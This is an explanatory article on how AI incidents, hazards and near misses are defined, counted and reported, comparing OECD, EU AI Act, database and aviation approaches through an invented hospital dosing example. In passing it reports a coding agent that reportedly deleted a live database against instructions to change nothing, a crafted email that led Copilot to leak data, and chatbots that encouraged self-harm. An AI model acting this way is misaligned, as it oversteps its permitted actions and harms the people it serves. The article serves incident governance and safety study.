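# How AI incidents and near misses are named and classified

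## What an incident label does

In the loosest sense, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian and a coding assistant deleting a company's database. Researchers, regulators and companies record such events for much the same reason airlines do, to stop them from happening again. Records also help people notice new risks, check whether safeguards work and price insurance, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

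That paper found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A year later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the main definitions still conflicted. Only some of these include events that could have done harm but did not. The definition affects which events organisations monitor, report and investigate.

### The basic terms

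Much of the vocabulary comes from older safety fields. A **hazard** is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not, such as a loose stair carpet. A **near miss** is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance or a late intervention, as when someone trips on the carpet and grabs the banister. An **accident**, in ordinary speech, is an unintended event that does harm.

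**Incident** is the general word for a recorded event, but its definition varies. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) explains that in aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is a case in which the risk of an accident rises substantially. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns crew members first. The definitions for AI proposed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserve "incident" for events that do harm. A close call that an airline files as an incident would therefore be a hazard in the OECD's terms.

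**Severity** is how bad an event was or could have been, and a severity scale sorts events into ordered levels of severity. A **reporting threshold** is the test an event must meet before someone has to report it. A hospital might grade an event as severe and still not have to report it, if the law uses some other test for reporting.

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI system to recommend drug doses, and for one drug it recommends ten times the right dose. The table follows this fault through five stages to show how the terms relate. Its last column gives the matching category from a real scale, the *NCC MERP Index for Categorizing Medication Errors*, which the Indian Health Service, a US government agency, includes in its manual.

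| Stage | What happens | Usual term | Medication-error index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The fault exists, but nobody has used it | Hazard | A: circumstances with the capacity to cause error |
| (b) | A pharmacist catches the order | Near miss | B: the error did not reach the patient |
| (c) | A nurse gives the dose and the patient is unharmed | Near miss, or "no harm incident" | C: the error reached the patient without harm |
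| (d) | One patient dies | Accident, and an incident on nearly any definition | I: the error may have contributed to a death |
| (e) | Sixty patients die across many hospitals | Mass-casualty event, if a number defines it | I, for each death |

Medicine has names even for the early stages. EMER, a register of events in emergency medicine, uses "reportable circumstance" for a situation with significant potential for harm in which no incident occurred. One of its examples matches stage (a) almost exactly: a team brings a defibrillator to an emergency and discovers that it does not work, but nobody needs it. Usage differs at stage (c). The glossary of Hamad Medical Corporation, a hospital group in Qatar, limits "near miss" to incidents that did not reach the patient, so a patient who swallows ten times the dose and feels fine has had a "no harm incident". In everyday English, most people would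 call that a near miss.

The index also puts one death and sixty deaths in the same category, because it grades what happened to an individual patient. Distinguishing (d) from (e) requires a different scale.

### What follows from the choice of word

An incident label most directly affects how many incidents are counted. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools as well as answering questions. In one record, from July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but no source documented harm to a customer. The total is 487 if both kinds of event count as incidents, but 184 if an incident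 requires that a real party suffered a real consequence.

Neither total measures how dangerous agents are. Kumar and colleagues point out that the share of records with real harm, 38%, mostly reflects how the events came to light. Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations account for 285 of the records, and only five of those involve harm. A registry that searched more security bulletins would show a lower share even if agents behaved no better.

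The number of incidents in a database depends as much on what counts as one entry as on the test for entry. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched two public databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database and 77 in the OECD's monitor. Six of the 12 were individual cases. Of the 77, only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbot behaviour.

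Stage (e) of the hospital example raises the same difficulty, because sixty deaths from one fault might count as one incident, as sixty, or as one for each hospital. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count the harm when one model fails across many separate deployments as an open problem. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the database's editors a working answer. They can record a later event as a "variant" of the first if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. They may still open a separate incident where merging the events would hide different places or different institutional responses. This is sensible, and it makes the total number of incidents depend on editorial judgement.

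A label can also create a legal duty. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", and Sidhu and colleagues explain that the deadline depends on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days otherwise. If the hospital's dosing system falls within the Act's high-risk category, the death at (d) must be reported within ten days, but the pharmacist's catch at (b) does not have to be reported, even though the software fault is the same.

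Reporting duties also depend on who is involved. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, use the term "critical safety incident", and Mengesha and colleagues note that these laws bind only a handful of developers of the most advanced models. A firm that sold only dosing software would not have to report under either law, even at (e). Ordinary rules on medicines and medical devices might still apply, but officials would then record the event as a drug error or a device fault, and someone searching for AI incidents might never find it.

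The label also affects what the public takes the event to be. "Accident" suggests that nobody meant it. "Malfunction" suggests that the manufacturer is at fault, and "misuse" that the user is, often before anyone has investigated. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explained the choice of its name in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" would have excluded intended harm, such as a poisoner tampering with the hospital's system. "Hazards" and "threats" do not name events, and "catastrophes" and "crashes" were too specific. The database uses "incident" because the word implies little about what happened.

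That vagueness is politically useful. McGregor also observed in the talk that information about accidents and malfunctions is both safety data and relevant to product liability, which makes it politically awkward to collect. A company needs a list of its product's failures to fix them, but an injured customer's lawyer could use the same list in a lawsuit. The early database left its incidents untitled because its corporate and non-profit partners would have struggled to agree on titles. Editors now write titles, and Atherton and McGregor instruct them to use "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts remain in dispute.

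### Where the public records come from

Most of the figures people quote about AI incidents come from four public collections, all of which rely directly or indirectly on press coverage.

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018. Other people were already keeping lists on Google Docs and GitHub, among them Catherine Olsson in technology, Patrick Hall in legal practice and Charlie Pownall in reputation management. McGregor complained in 2020 that these lists were hard to search, incomplete and shaped by one person's view. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant, Sam Yoon, built the first set of cases. Yoon started with links gathered by Olsson and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, took search terms from those links, and read the relevant-looking results on the first three pages of each Google search. Unlike the aviation industry,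 which US law requires to report its incidents and accidents, AI companies then had no legal duty to report theirs, so the database describes its contents as "public incidents", those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover.

Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. A report in this database is a source document, and several can support one incident. By 2020, the entry on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes had 18 reports. The collection held just over 1,000 reports that year and 6,173 by May 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618. Some submissions didn't fit the database's definition of an incident, which McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called "eventy" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. These had built up into a backlog, so they created a separate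 category, the "issue", for risks without an event. The hospital's unused fault at (a) would be classified as an issue.

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public resource, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry in a catalogue of tools. Its editors select cases by hand from public sources and accept submissions. The project's original focus on reputation helps explain why it includes controversies as well as injuries.

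The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. They also sort the individual articles, and the label given to most of an event's articles overrides the event's original label. For example, if a model labels an event an incident but classes two of its three articles as describing a hazard, the event's label changes to hazard. The monitor examines about 1,000 events a day and keeps few of them (the OECD's page gives both 10 and 30 as the daily figure). Articles that appear more than four days after the event are likely to enter as a separate event, which helps explain the duplicates that Mengesha and colleagues had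 to remove.

The fourth collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes all of its roughly 1,600 cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify each by cause, type of risk and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges that voluntary reporting biases the sample. Reclassifying the cases can't correct this, because incidents that nobody submitted are still missing.

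News-based databases are biased towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English and away from slow, diffuse harm, as Mengesha and colleagues note. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, adds that they over-represent large English-speaking companies. In the hospital example, sixty deaths would make the news everywhere, one death might if the family sued, and the pharmacist's catch would almost certainly not be reported outside the hospital. The AI Incident Database's definition includes near misses, but this makes little difference when its sources rarely mention them.

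### Definitions and taxonomies

A definition sets which events count, and a taxonomy sorts those events into kinds. Sidhu and colleagues argue that disagreement over definitions does damage, while disagreement between taxonomies is often healthy. Legal definitions set obligations, so a company subject to two conflicting definitions has a problem, and someone must eventually reconcile them. Taxonomies answer different questions about the same event, so one database can use several at once. The AI Incident Database does this, although nobody has applied any of its taxonomies to the whole collection.

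Two of the taxonomies hosted by the AI Incident Database sort by cause. Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure caused the incident, and marks each entry as known or potential. The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.

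Two other schemes sort incidents by harm. The AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible from intangible harm. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* also separates harm that occurred from harm that may yet occur. MIT's domain taxonomy places each case in one of seven areas of risk, such as discrimination or malicious use, which have 24 subdivisions in total.

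The death at (d) fits all four without contradiction. The failure in the dose-recommending system was unintentional, happened after deployment, did tangible harm to a patient's health, and belongs under system safety and failures. An engineer and a hospital regulator would want different parts of that description.

Two people who agree on a taxonomy may still apply it differently. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same ten incidents, using the same documents and instructions. Their agreement on severity of harm scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was small, and some of the source reports were incomplete.

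Disagreement over how to classify an incident is noise to a researcher who plots trends, but it becomes more serious once a law attaches a duty to a category. Under EU rules, a company may have two days or fifteen to report an incident, depending on the kind of harm. Similarly, disagreement between two reviewers over whether an event rates a 2 or a 3 on a severity scale may be harmless until a regulator requires a report for every event rated 3 or higher.

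## The view that an incident requires actual harm

The simplest rule for a reporting duty is to require a report only when an AI system has harmed someone or something. The OECD and the European Union both use this threshold. Under this rule, the fault in the hospital's dosing system is a hazard until it harms a patient, even if it has come close to doing so.

### The OECD's definitions

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out five terms for the OECD. An **AI incident** is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems "directly or indirectly leads ..." at least one of four harms:

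- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An **AI hazard** has the same definition, except that it "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms. The other three terms add degrees of severity.

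| Term | Harm | Test |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Potential | Could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | Potential | Could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |
| AI incident | Actual | Led to at least one of the four harms |
| Serious AI incident | Actual | Led to a death or to a serious form of one of the harms (disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible) |
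| AI disaster | Actual | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" |

"Harm" has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. Health includes mental health, and financial loss counts as harm to property. Training a model on proprietary data might infringe copyright, so an incident can happen before anyone uses the model. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to define "serious".

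An AI disaster is defined by whether the affected community can cope, not by a set number of deaths. Perset and Aranda adapted this definition from those of the United Nations' disaster office and the Red Cross. Sixty deaths in a week might overwhelm a town with one small hospital. The same number spread across a large country over a year probably would not, and the OECD would call that a serious incident.

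### How near misses became hazards

The definitions took more than 18 months of discussion, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. Early on, near misses had their own category. In *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023) described a scale that ran from hazard through near miss and incident to severe incident. In their self-driving car example, a car on sale with a known defect is a hazard. If the car fails to stop at a junction, that is a near miss if it hits nobody and an incident if it does harm.

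The OECD's experts eventually counted near misses as hazards because they saw no objective way to tell when an event had come close to causing harm. Their draft definition had limited near misses to cases where people escaped harm "as a matter of circumstance and not due to safety measures". That definition is hard to apply to the pharmacist's catch at (b), which most people would call a near miss, because checking orders is part of a pharmacist's job and the catch could equally be a safety measure that worked.

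The merger loses some information. The unused fault at (a) and the overdose that happened to leave a patient unharmed at (c) are now both hazards, although a hospital would surely treat the second as more urgent. The merger also departs from common usage in aviation and elsewhere. Perset and colleagues found that in technical standards an "incident" usually has the potential to do harm, whether or not it does any.

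### The OECD's reporting form

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, turned the definitions into a form that any country could adopt. They gathered 88 possible fields from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Ten of those appeared in at least three of the schemes, and the other 19 filled gaps. Seven fields are mandatory:

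- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it are optional. This makes it easier for a patient's relative to file a report, but a regulator might then receive a valid report and not know which product to investigate, unless the description names it.

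The severity field includes "hazard" and "serious hazard" as options, so the form accepts near misses even though the definition of an incident excludes them. The OECD's distinction between actual and potential harm therefore determines what an event is called, while each country decides which events companies must report.

### The EU's "serious incident"

The OECD's definitions bind nobody, but the EU's AI Act is law. The two are similar partly because the OECD's experts drew on drafts of the Act, so their agreement is not independent support for the harm requirement. Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident or malfunction counts as serious if it causes, even indirectly, one of four outcomes:

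- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to death, serious damage or disruption of infrastructure, but the final text omits those words. They would have brought in near misses and perhaps even faults that had never been triggered.

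*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to report incidents to a national authority. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. The final deadline is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of EU law that protects individuals, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other incidents. It runs from the day the provider, or sometimes the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident.

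The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that might obscure the cause.

Article 73 makes an exception for medical devices. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires its provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Software that recommends drug doses is probably a medical device. If so, the ten-day deadline would not apply even to the death at (d).

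The EU's Medical Device Regulation would cover that death instead, and it keeps the wider wording. Its definition of a serious incident includes malfunctions that "might have led" to a patient's death. The older law therefore covers the error the pharmacist caught at (b), while the AI Act would not require a report of the death at (d). The table compares the definitions, assuming a tenfold dose could kill.

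| Hospital case | OECD | AI Act, if the system is high-risk and not a medical device | Medical Device Regulation, if it is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Unused fault | Serious hazard | Not a serious incident | Possibly a serious incident |
| (b) Pharmacist catches the order | Serious hazard | Not a serious incident | Serious incident |
| (c) Patient gets the dose, unharmed | Serious hazard | Not a serious incident | Serious incident |
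| (d) One death | Serious incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| (e) Sixty deaths | Serious incident, or a disaster if a community struggles to cope | Serious incident | Serious incident |

Case (a) is uncertain under the Medical Device Regulation because it depends on whether a fault that nobody has triggered counts as a malfunction. Neither the AI Act nor the medication-error index has a separate category for case (e).

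### When the EU duties apply

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may not yet oblige anyone to report. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several other parts of the Act in July 2026, including the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now take effect in December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not postpone the reporting duty, so the duty applies to providers of high-risk systems before the rules that identify those systems are in force.

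The amended Act covers a high-risk system on the market before those dates only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged dosing system indefinitely without Article 73 applying to its maker.

The guidance is also late. Article 73 required the European Commission to publish it by 2 August 2025. The Commission instead released a draft, with a reporting template, and took comments until 7 November that year. The law firm Latham & Watkins said the final version was expected to apply from August 2026, but there was still no sign of it in early December.

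The Act places a separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The chapter containing that duty has applied since August 2025, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 113*.

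Article 55 does not set a deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, does. It uses the same limits of two, ten and fifteen days, and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including those in which a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leave the developer's control. Stolen weights may not have hurt anyone yet, so this rule comes close to requiring reports of a hazard.

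It is not always clear whether the EU AI Act requires a company to report an incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act covered the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but may not cover future incidents.

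### The case for requiring harm

Actual harm leaves evidence that investigators can check, such as the body and medical records after a death. For a near miss, they have to judge what would have happened if, say, the pharmacist who caught the error had been on a break. The OECD's experts looked for an objective test of how close an event came to causing harm, but abandoned the attempt.

This matters most when an authority can fine a company for failing to report. It seems fair to punish a company that knew its product had killed someone and kept quiet, but it is harder to justify punishing one that misjudged how close a harmless event had come to killing someone. The 2021 wording would have made this judgement especially difficult. The Act treats systems as high-risk largely because their failures might hurt people, so almost any fault in such a system "might lead" to serious harm. A cautious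 company would have reported nearly everything and a bold one very little, and neither could have been confident that it had followed the law.

The cautious company's reports could also overwhelm the regulator. Under the draft guidance, an incident or malfunction may include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. If a system at one hospital reads 10,000 medical scans a month and misclassifies 3% of them, the company could file 300 reports a month from that hospital alone. The regulator would have to read all of them to find the few patients who were harmed, whereas the company would do that sorting under a rule that requires harm.

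A regulator can make reporting compulsory only when harm has occurred and still collect near misses in other ways. Participants in the OECD's workshops warned that mandatory reporting could discourage companies from reporting on themselves, and so might capture near misses less well. If they are right, a regulator might do better to require reports of harm and invite voluntary reports of everything else.

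This is a strong argument for limiting legal duties, but it gives less reason to limit what people call an incident. The flood of reports is also only a prediction. EU legislators evidently thought the wider wording was workable for medical devices, where faults are fairly common.

### Tracing indirect causes

Verifying that an AI system led to a patient's death is usually much harder than verifying the death itself. Both the OECD and the EU include indirect causes, and the OECD's reporting form lists causes including overreliance, misuse and human error. In one of the form's examples, which is close to the hospital's situation, a diagnostic tool suggests the wrong treatment and a physician accepts it. The form classes this as an indirect link through overreliance. The death at (d) is therefore still an AI incident even though a nurse gave the dose.

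This is sensible, because otherwise a company could keep most harms from counting as incidents by having a person approve each decision. But neither definition specifies how indirect a cause can be. If the hospital trusted its new system so much that it cut its pharmacy staff, and a patient then died from a handwritten prescription that nobody checked, the AI system would arguably have contributed to the death without recommending anything. Participants in the OECD's workshops foresaw such difficulties and asked for guidelines on what it means to cause an incident, nearly cause one or contribute to one.

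Article 73 lowers the standard of proof to allow for uncertainty about the cause. A reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough, and for a death the provider must report as soon as it suspects one. Waiting for proof could take months. The provider still has to judge probabilities, which the harm requirement was supposed to avoid, but the judgement is narrower than for a near miss because the harm has already happened and only its cause is in doubt.

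Causation is even harder to establish when several systems interact. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance for assuming one system, one occurrence and one cause. It gives the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised the prices drivers paid. The algorithms did not explicitly coordinate, and no single one had to malfunction.

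The objection applies more to the EU's drafting than to the harm requirement. The OECD's definition refers to "one or more AI systems", and Perset and Aranda explicitly include incidents that arise from interactions between systems. The Commission could add similar language to its guidance and still require actual harm.

### Rights violations as harm

An AI system can infringe fundamental rights without injuring anyone or costing them money. In 2023, Perset and colleagues gave the example of an employer that uses facial recognition to monitor its staff without their knowledge or consent. Such a system may work exactly as its maker intended. A definition limited to injuries and financial losses would exclude this case and much discrimination, which is a good reason to include infringements of rights.

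Counting rights violations as harm weakens the claim that harm is easy to verify. A court can take years to decide whether a recruitment tool unlawfully discriminates against women, but the AI Act gives the tool's provider fifteen days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Discrimination may also be impossible to detect in a single case, because a biased tool can reject a qualified woman for what looks like an ordinary reason. Some workshop participants wanted to count only the kinds of rights infringement that courts had already recognised. Others doubted that rights violations were a good basis for identifying incidents, since tangible harm can be so difficult to demonstrate.

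The AI Act's wording makes the problem worse because it requires only an infringement of fundamental rights for a serious incident, whereas the OECD requires a *serious* violation. Read literally, the Act counts a minor infringement as a serious incident, but not a minor injury. The medical-device exception also means that makers of AI medical devices report deaths under another law and have to report only rights infringements, the hardest harm to verify, under the Act.

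### Harm the developer cannot see

A company can report only the harm it knows about, and the maker of the dosing software relies on hospital staff to tell it about harm on the wards. If the patient at (d) was old and very ill, doctors might blame the illness, and nobody would think to contact the company. The ten-day limit starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so it would never begin. The sixty deaths at (e) might also go unreported if each hospital saw only one death that seemed unremarkable, because nobody would notice the pattern.

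The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to monitor their high-risk systems after selling them. A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, summarised in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, recommends continuous performance indicators and automated alerts. These would help if a system's accuracy fell over time. But they might miss the hospital's fault, which affects one drug and has been there from the start, so no change would set off an alert.

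The OECD's framework instead allows anyone to submit a report. Participants in the OECD's workshop expected most reports to come from the people harmed rather than from industry. But the family of a patient who died may not know that software recommended the dose. The pharmacist in (b) is much better placed to spot the fault, because the screen shows both the wrong dose and the name of the system that recommended it. The AI Act does not require anyone to report the error, because the pharmacist caught it in time.

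## The view that near misses belong in the record

People who want near misses in the record think that leaving them out throws away useful lessons. The pharmacist who catches the tenfold overdose at (b) has seen a fault that the maker of the dosing software needs to know about, and can describe it without a patient having died.

Near misses also greatly outnumber injuries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's review of incident reporting in nine industries, cites a study of hospital reports in which 82% of safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. A hospital that recorded only major harm would learn from fewer than 1% of these incidents.

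### Three wider definitions

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as any alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. "Near harm" is its term for a near miss. A near miss and a death can therefore both be incidents, and editors record them in the same way.

The AIAAIC Repository also includes potential harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition, which covers a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and "causes or potentially causes harm". The event must also be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The pharmacist's catch could have prevented a death, but it would probably not qualify, because nobody outside the hospital hears about it and it doesn't disrupt the ward.

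The third definition comes from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, set out what a compulsory report should contain, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. They keep the list of harms in the OECD's definition of "AI incident" but extend the term to near misses, so none of those harms has to have happened. They also want an independent agency to investigate, since a company may not know the cause when it first reports.

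A wide definition doesn't guarantee that a database will contain many near misses. When CSET researchers classified an early set of 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, they found 41 that had caused harm and only 15 near misses. They could not tell whether the other 44 had caused harm or were near misses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) overstated the problem when it said that the AI Incident Database and similar projects did not track near misses at all.

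### How near is near

Atherton and McGregor set a two-part test for near harm in their guide for the database's editors. The AI system must have helped to create a chain of events that "could readily have produced harm", and something independent of the system must have broken the chain. A built-in safeguard that works as designed does not count. It is near harm if a factory robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

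The idea is presumably that a system that stops itself has worked. But it can be hard to say where the system ends, because Atherton and McGregor allow an "AI system" to include its human operators and the workflow around it. If the hospital sends every order through a pharmacist, the pharmacist is arguably a built-in safeguard, and the catch at (b) is not near harm. Another of their examples suggests the opposite. When a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice, the event counts as near harm, although watching for fraud is surely part of the employee's job.

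Much the same problem led the OECD's experts to drop near misses as a category. Atherton and McGregor keep the category and describe their rules as defaults that editors may depart from. That works for a public archive, where a wrong decision does little harm and an editor can reverse it, but less well for a law that carries fines.

A near miss is easier to distinguish from a hazard, because a near miss requires an event. Wei and Heim add a "situation" between the two, in which a hazardous system has come into contact with the outside world but nothing has yet gone wrong. The table shows how these distinctions apply to the hospital's software.

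| What happens | Usual classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software has the fault, but no hospital has installed it | Software flaw, or hazard | The fault cannot reach a patient |
| A hospital installs it and stocks the drug | Hazard ("situation" for Wei and Heim) | Patients are exposed, but no order has gone wrong |
| A tester enters an imaginary patient and gets the wrong dose | Bad test result | Nobody could have received the dose |
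| The software's own dose limit blocks a real order | Usually not a near miss, under the AI Incident Database's test | A built-in safeguard worked |
| A pharmacist stops a real order | Near miss on most definitions | A person broke the chain |

A software flaw can be serious without being a near miss. One news story described how small changes to street signs can fool machine-learning systems. The AI Incident Database's editors did not count this as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the vulnerability. They would reconsider if a car drove through an altered stop sign and narrowly missed a cyclist.

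Test results are similar, as long as the test stays separate from the world. If the tester used the hospital's live system by mistake and the order reached a ward, the result would be a near miss, whatever the tester had intended. (US guidance of October 2026 also has a "control near-miss", a separate category that concerns how an AI agent behaves.)

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

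The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* recounts CNN's findings. An analyst at a Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report. Troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, found out how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

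CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. One source said the report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* concluded that the mistake could have led to a wider conflict but was "merely a misuse of resources" because officials caught it in time.

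Both descriptions can be true, because each is about how close the event came to a different harm. The military came very close to boarding the ship. A boarding might then have led to shooting, and shooting to a war, but nobody knows how likely either step was. Calling the event a near miss without naming the harm hides this difference. A useful record would list an armed boarding as imminent and war as a possible consequence.

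The event qualifies as near harm under the AI Incident Database's test if the officials' closer look was independent of the system. It also fits the CSET proposal. Under the OECD's definitions, it is a hazard, and probably a serious one. The EU's AI Act would not require a report even if the operation had gone ahead, because it does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Under AIAAIC's definition, the event could not count until it became public, months after it happened.

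One of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but nobody has published a count. If the services keep no shared record, an analyst at one command has little chance of learning from a false report at another.

### How aviation grades its close calls

Aviation has spent decades on the problem that the OECD's experts abandoned. Its international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains. Annex 13 has three main categories:

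- An **accident** kills or seriously injures someone, causes major structural damage to the aircraft, or leaves the aircraft missing or impossible to reach.
- A **serious incident** involves circumstances that indicate a "high probability of an accident".
- An **incident** is any other event that affects, or could affect, the safety of the flight.

The definitions of "accident" and "serious incident" apply from the time someone boards an aircraft intending to fly until everyone has got off. A note adds that the two differ "only in the result". Two airliners that miss each other by luck have therefore had a serious incident, and investigators should look for the same causes as if they had crashed. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) explains that countries must investigate accidents, but must investigate serious incidents only for aircraft above 2,250 kg.

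"High probability" sounds as vague as "near", so ICAO lists examples, such as a take-off from an occupied runway, and suggests a method for other cases. Investigators first consider whether the event could credibly have become an accident, then look at the defences that remained. If an accident would have required several defences to fail, the defences were effective. If few or none remained, or if only luck prevented an accident, they were limited, and the event is a serious incident.

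This method would work quite well for AI. When the pharmacist catches the order at (b), the nurse who would have given the dose might still have noticed the error. At (c), the patient has swallowed the drug and no checks remain. The method therefore ranks (c) above (b), whereas the OECD classifies both as hazards. There is also no need to decide whether the pharmacist is part of the system, because the ranking depends on how many checks were left and how reliable they were.

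#### Measured distances

Aviation uses a numerical threshold for some events. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a near mid-air collision as an event in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided, or in which a pilot or crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. The FAA evidently did not consider distance enough on its own. Aircraft flying in formation may be safe at 100 feet, and two fast aircraft on converging paths can be in great danger at 1,000 feet.

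The FAA grades runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be.

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | The parties narrowly avoided a collision |
| B | They came close enough for a significant chance of collision, and someone may have had to react quickly |
| C | They had ample time or distance to avoid a collision |
| D | Someone or something was in the wrong place, with no immediate safety consequences |

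Most runway incursions fall into categories C and D, so the FAA can record all of them without treating each as an emergency, and it can track A and B separately. A category D incursion, such as a lone truck on an empty runway, would barely qualify as a hazard in some AI schemes because it endangers nobody. It still belongs in the record because the same truck could cross an airliner's path at the same junction the next day.

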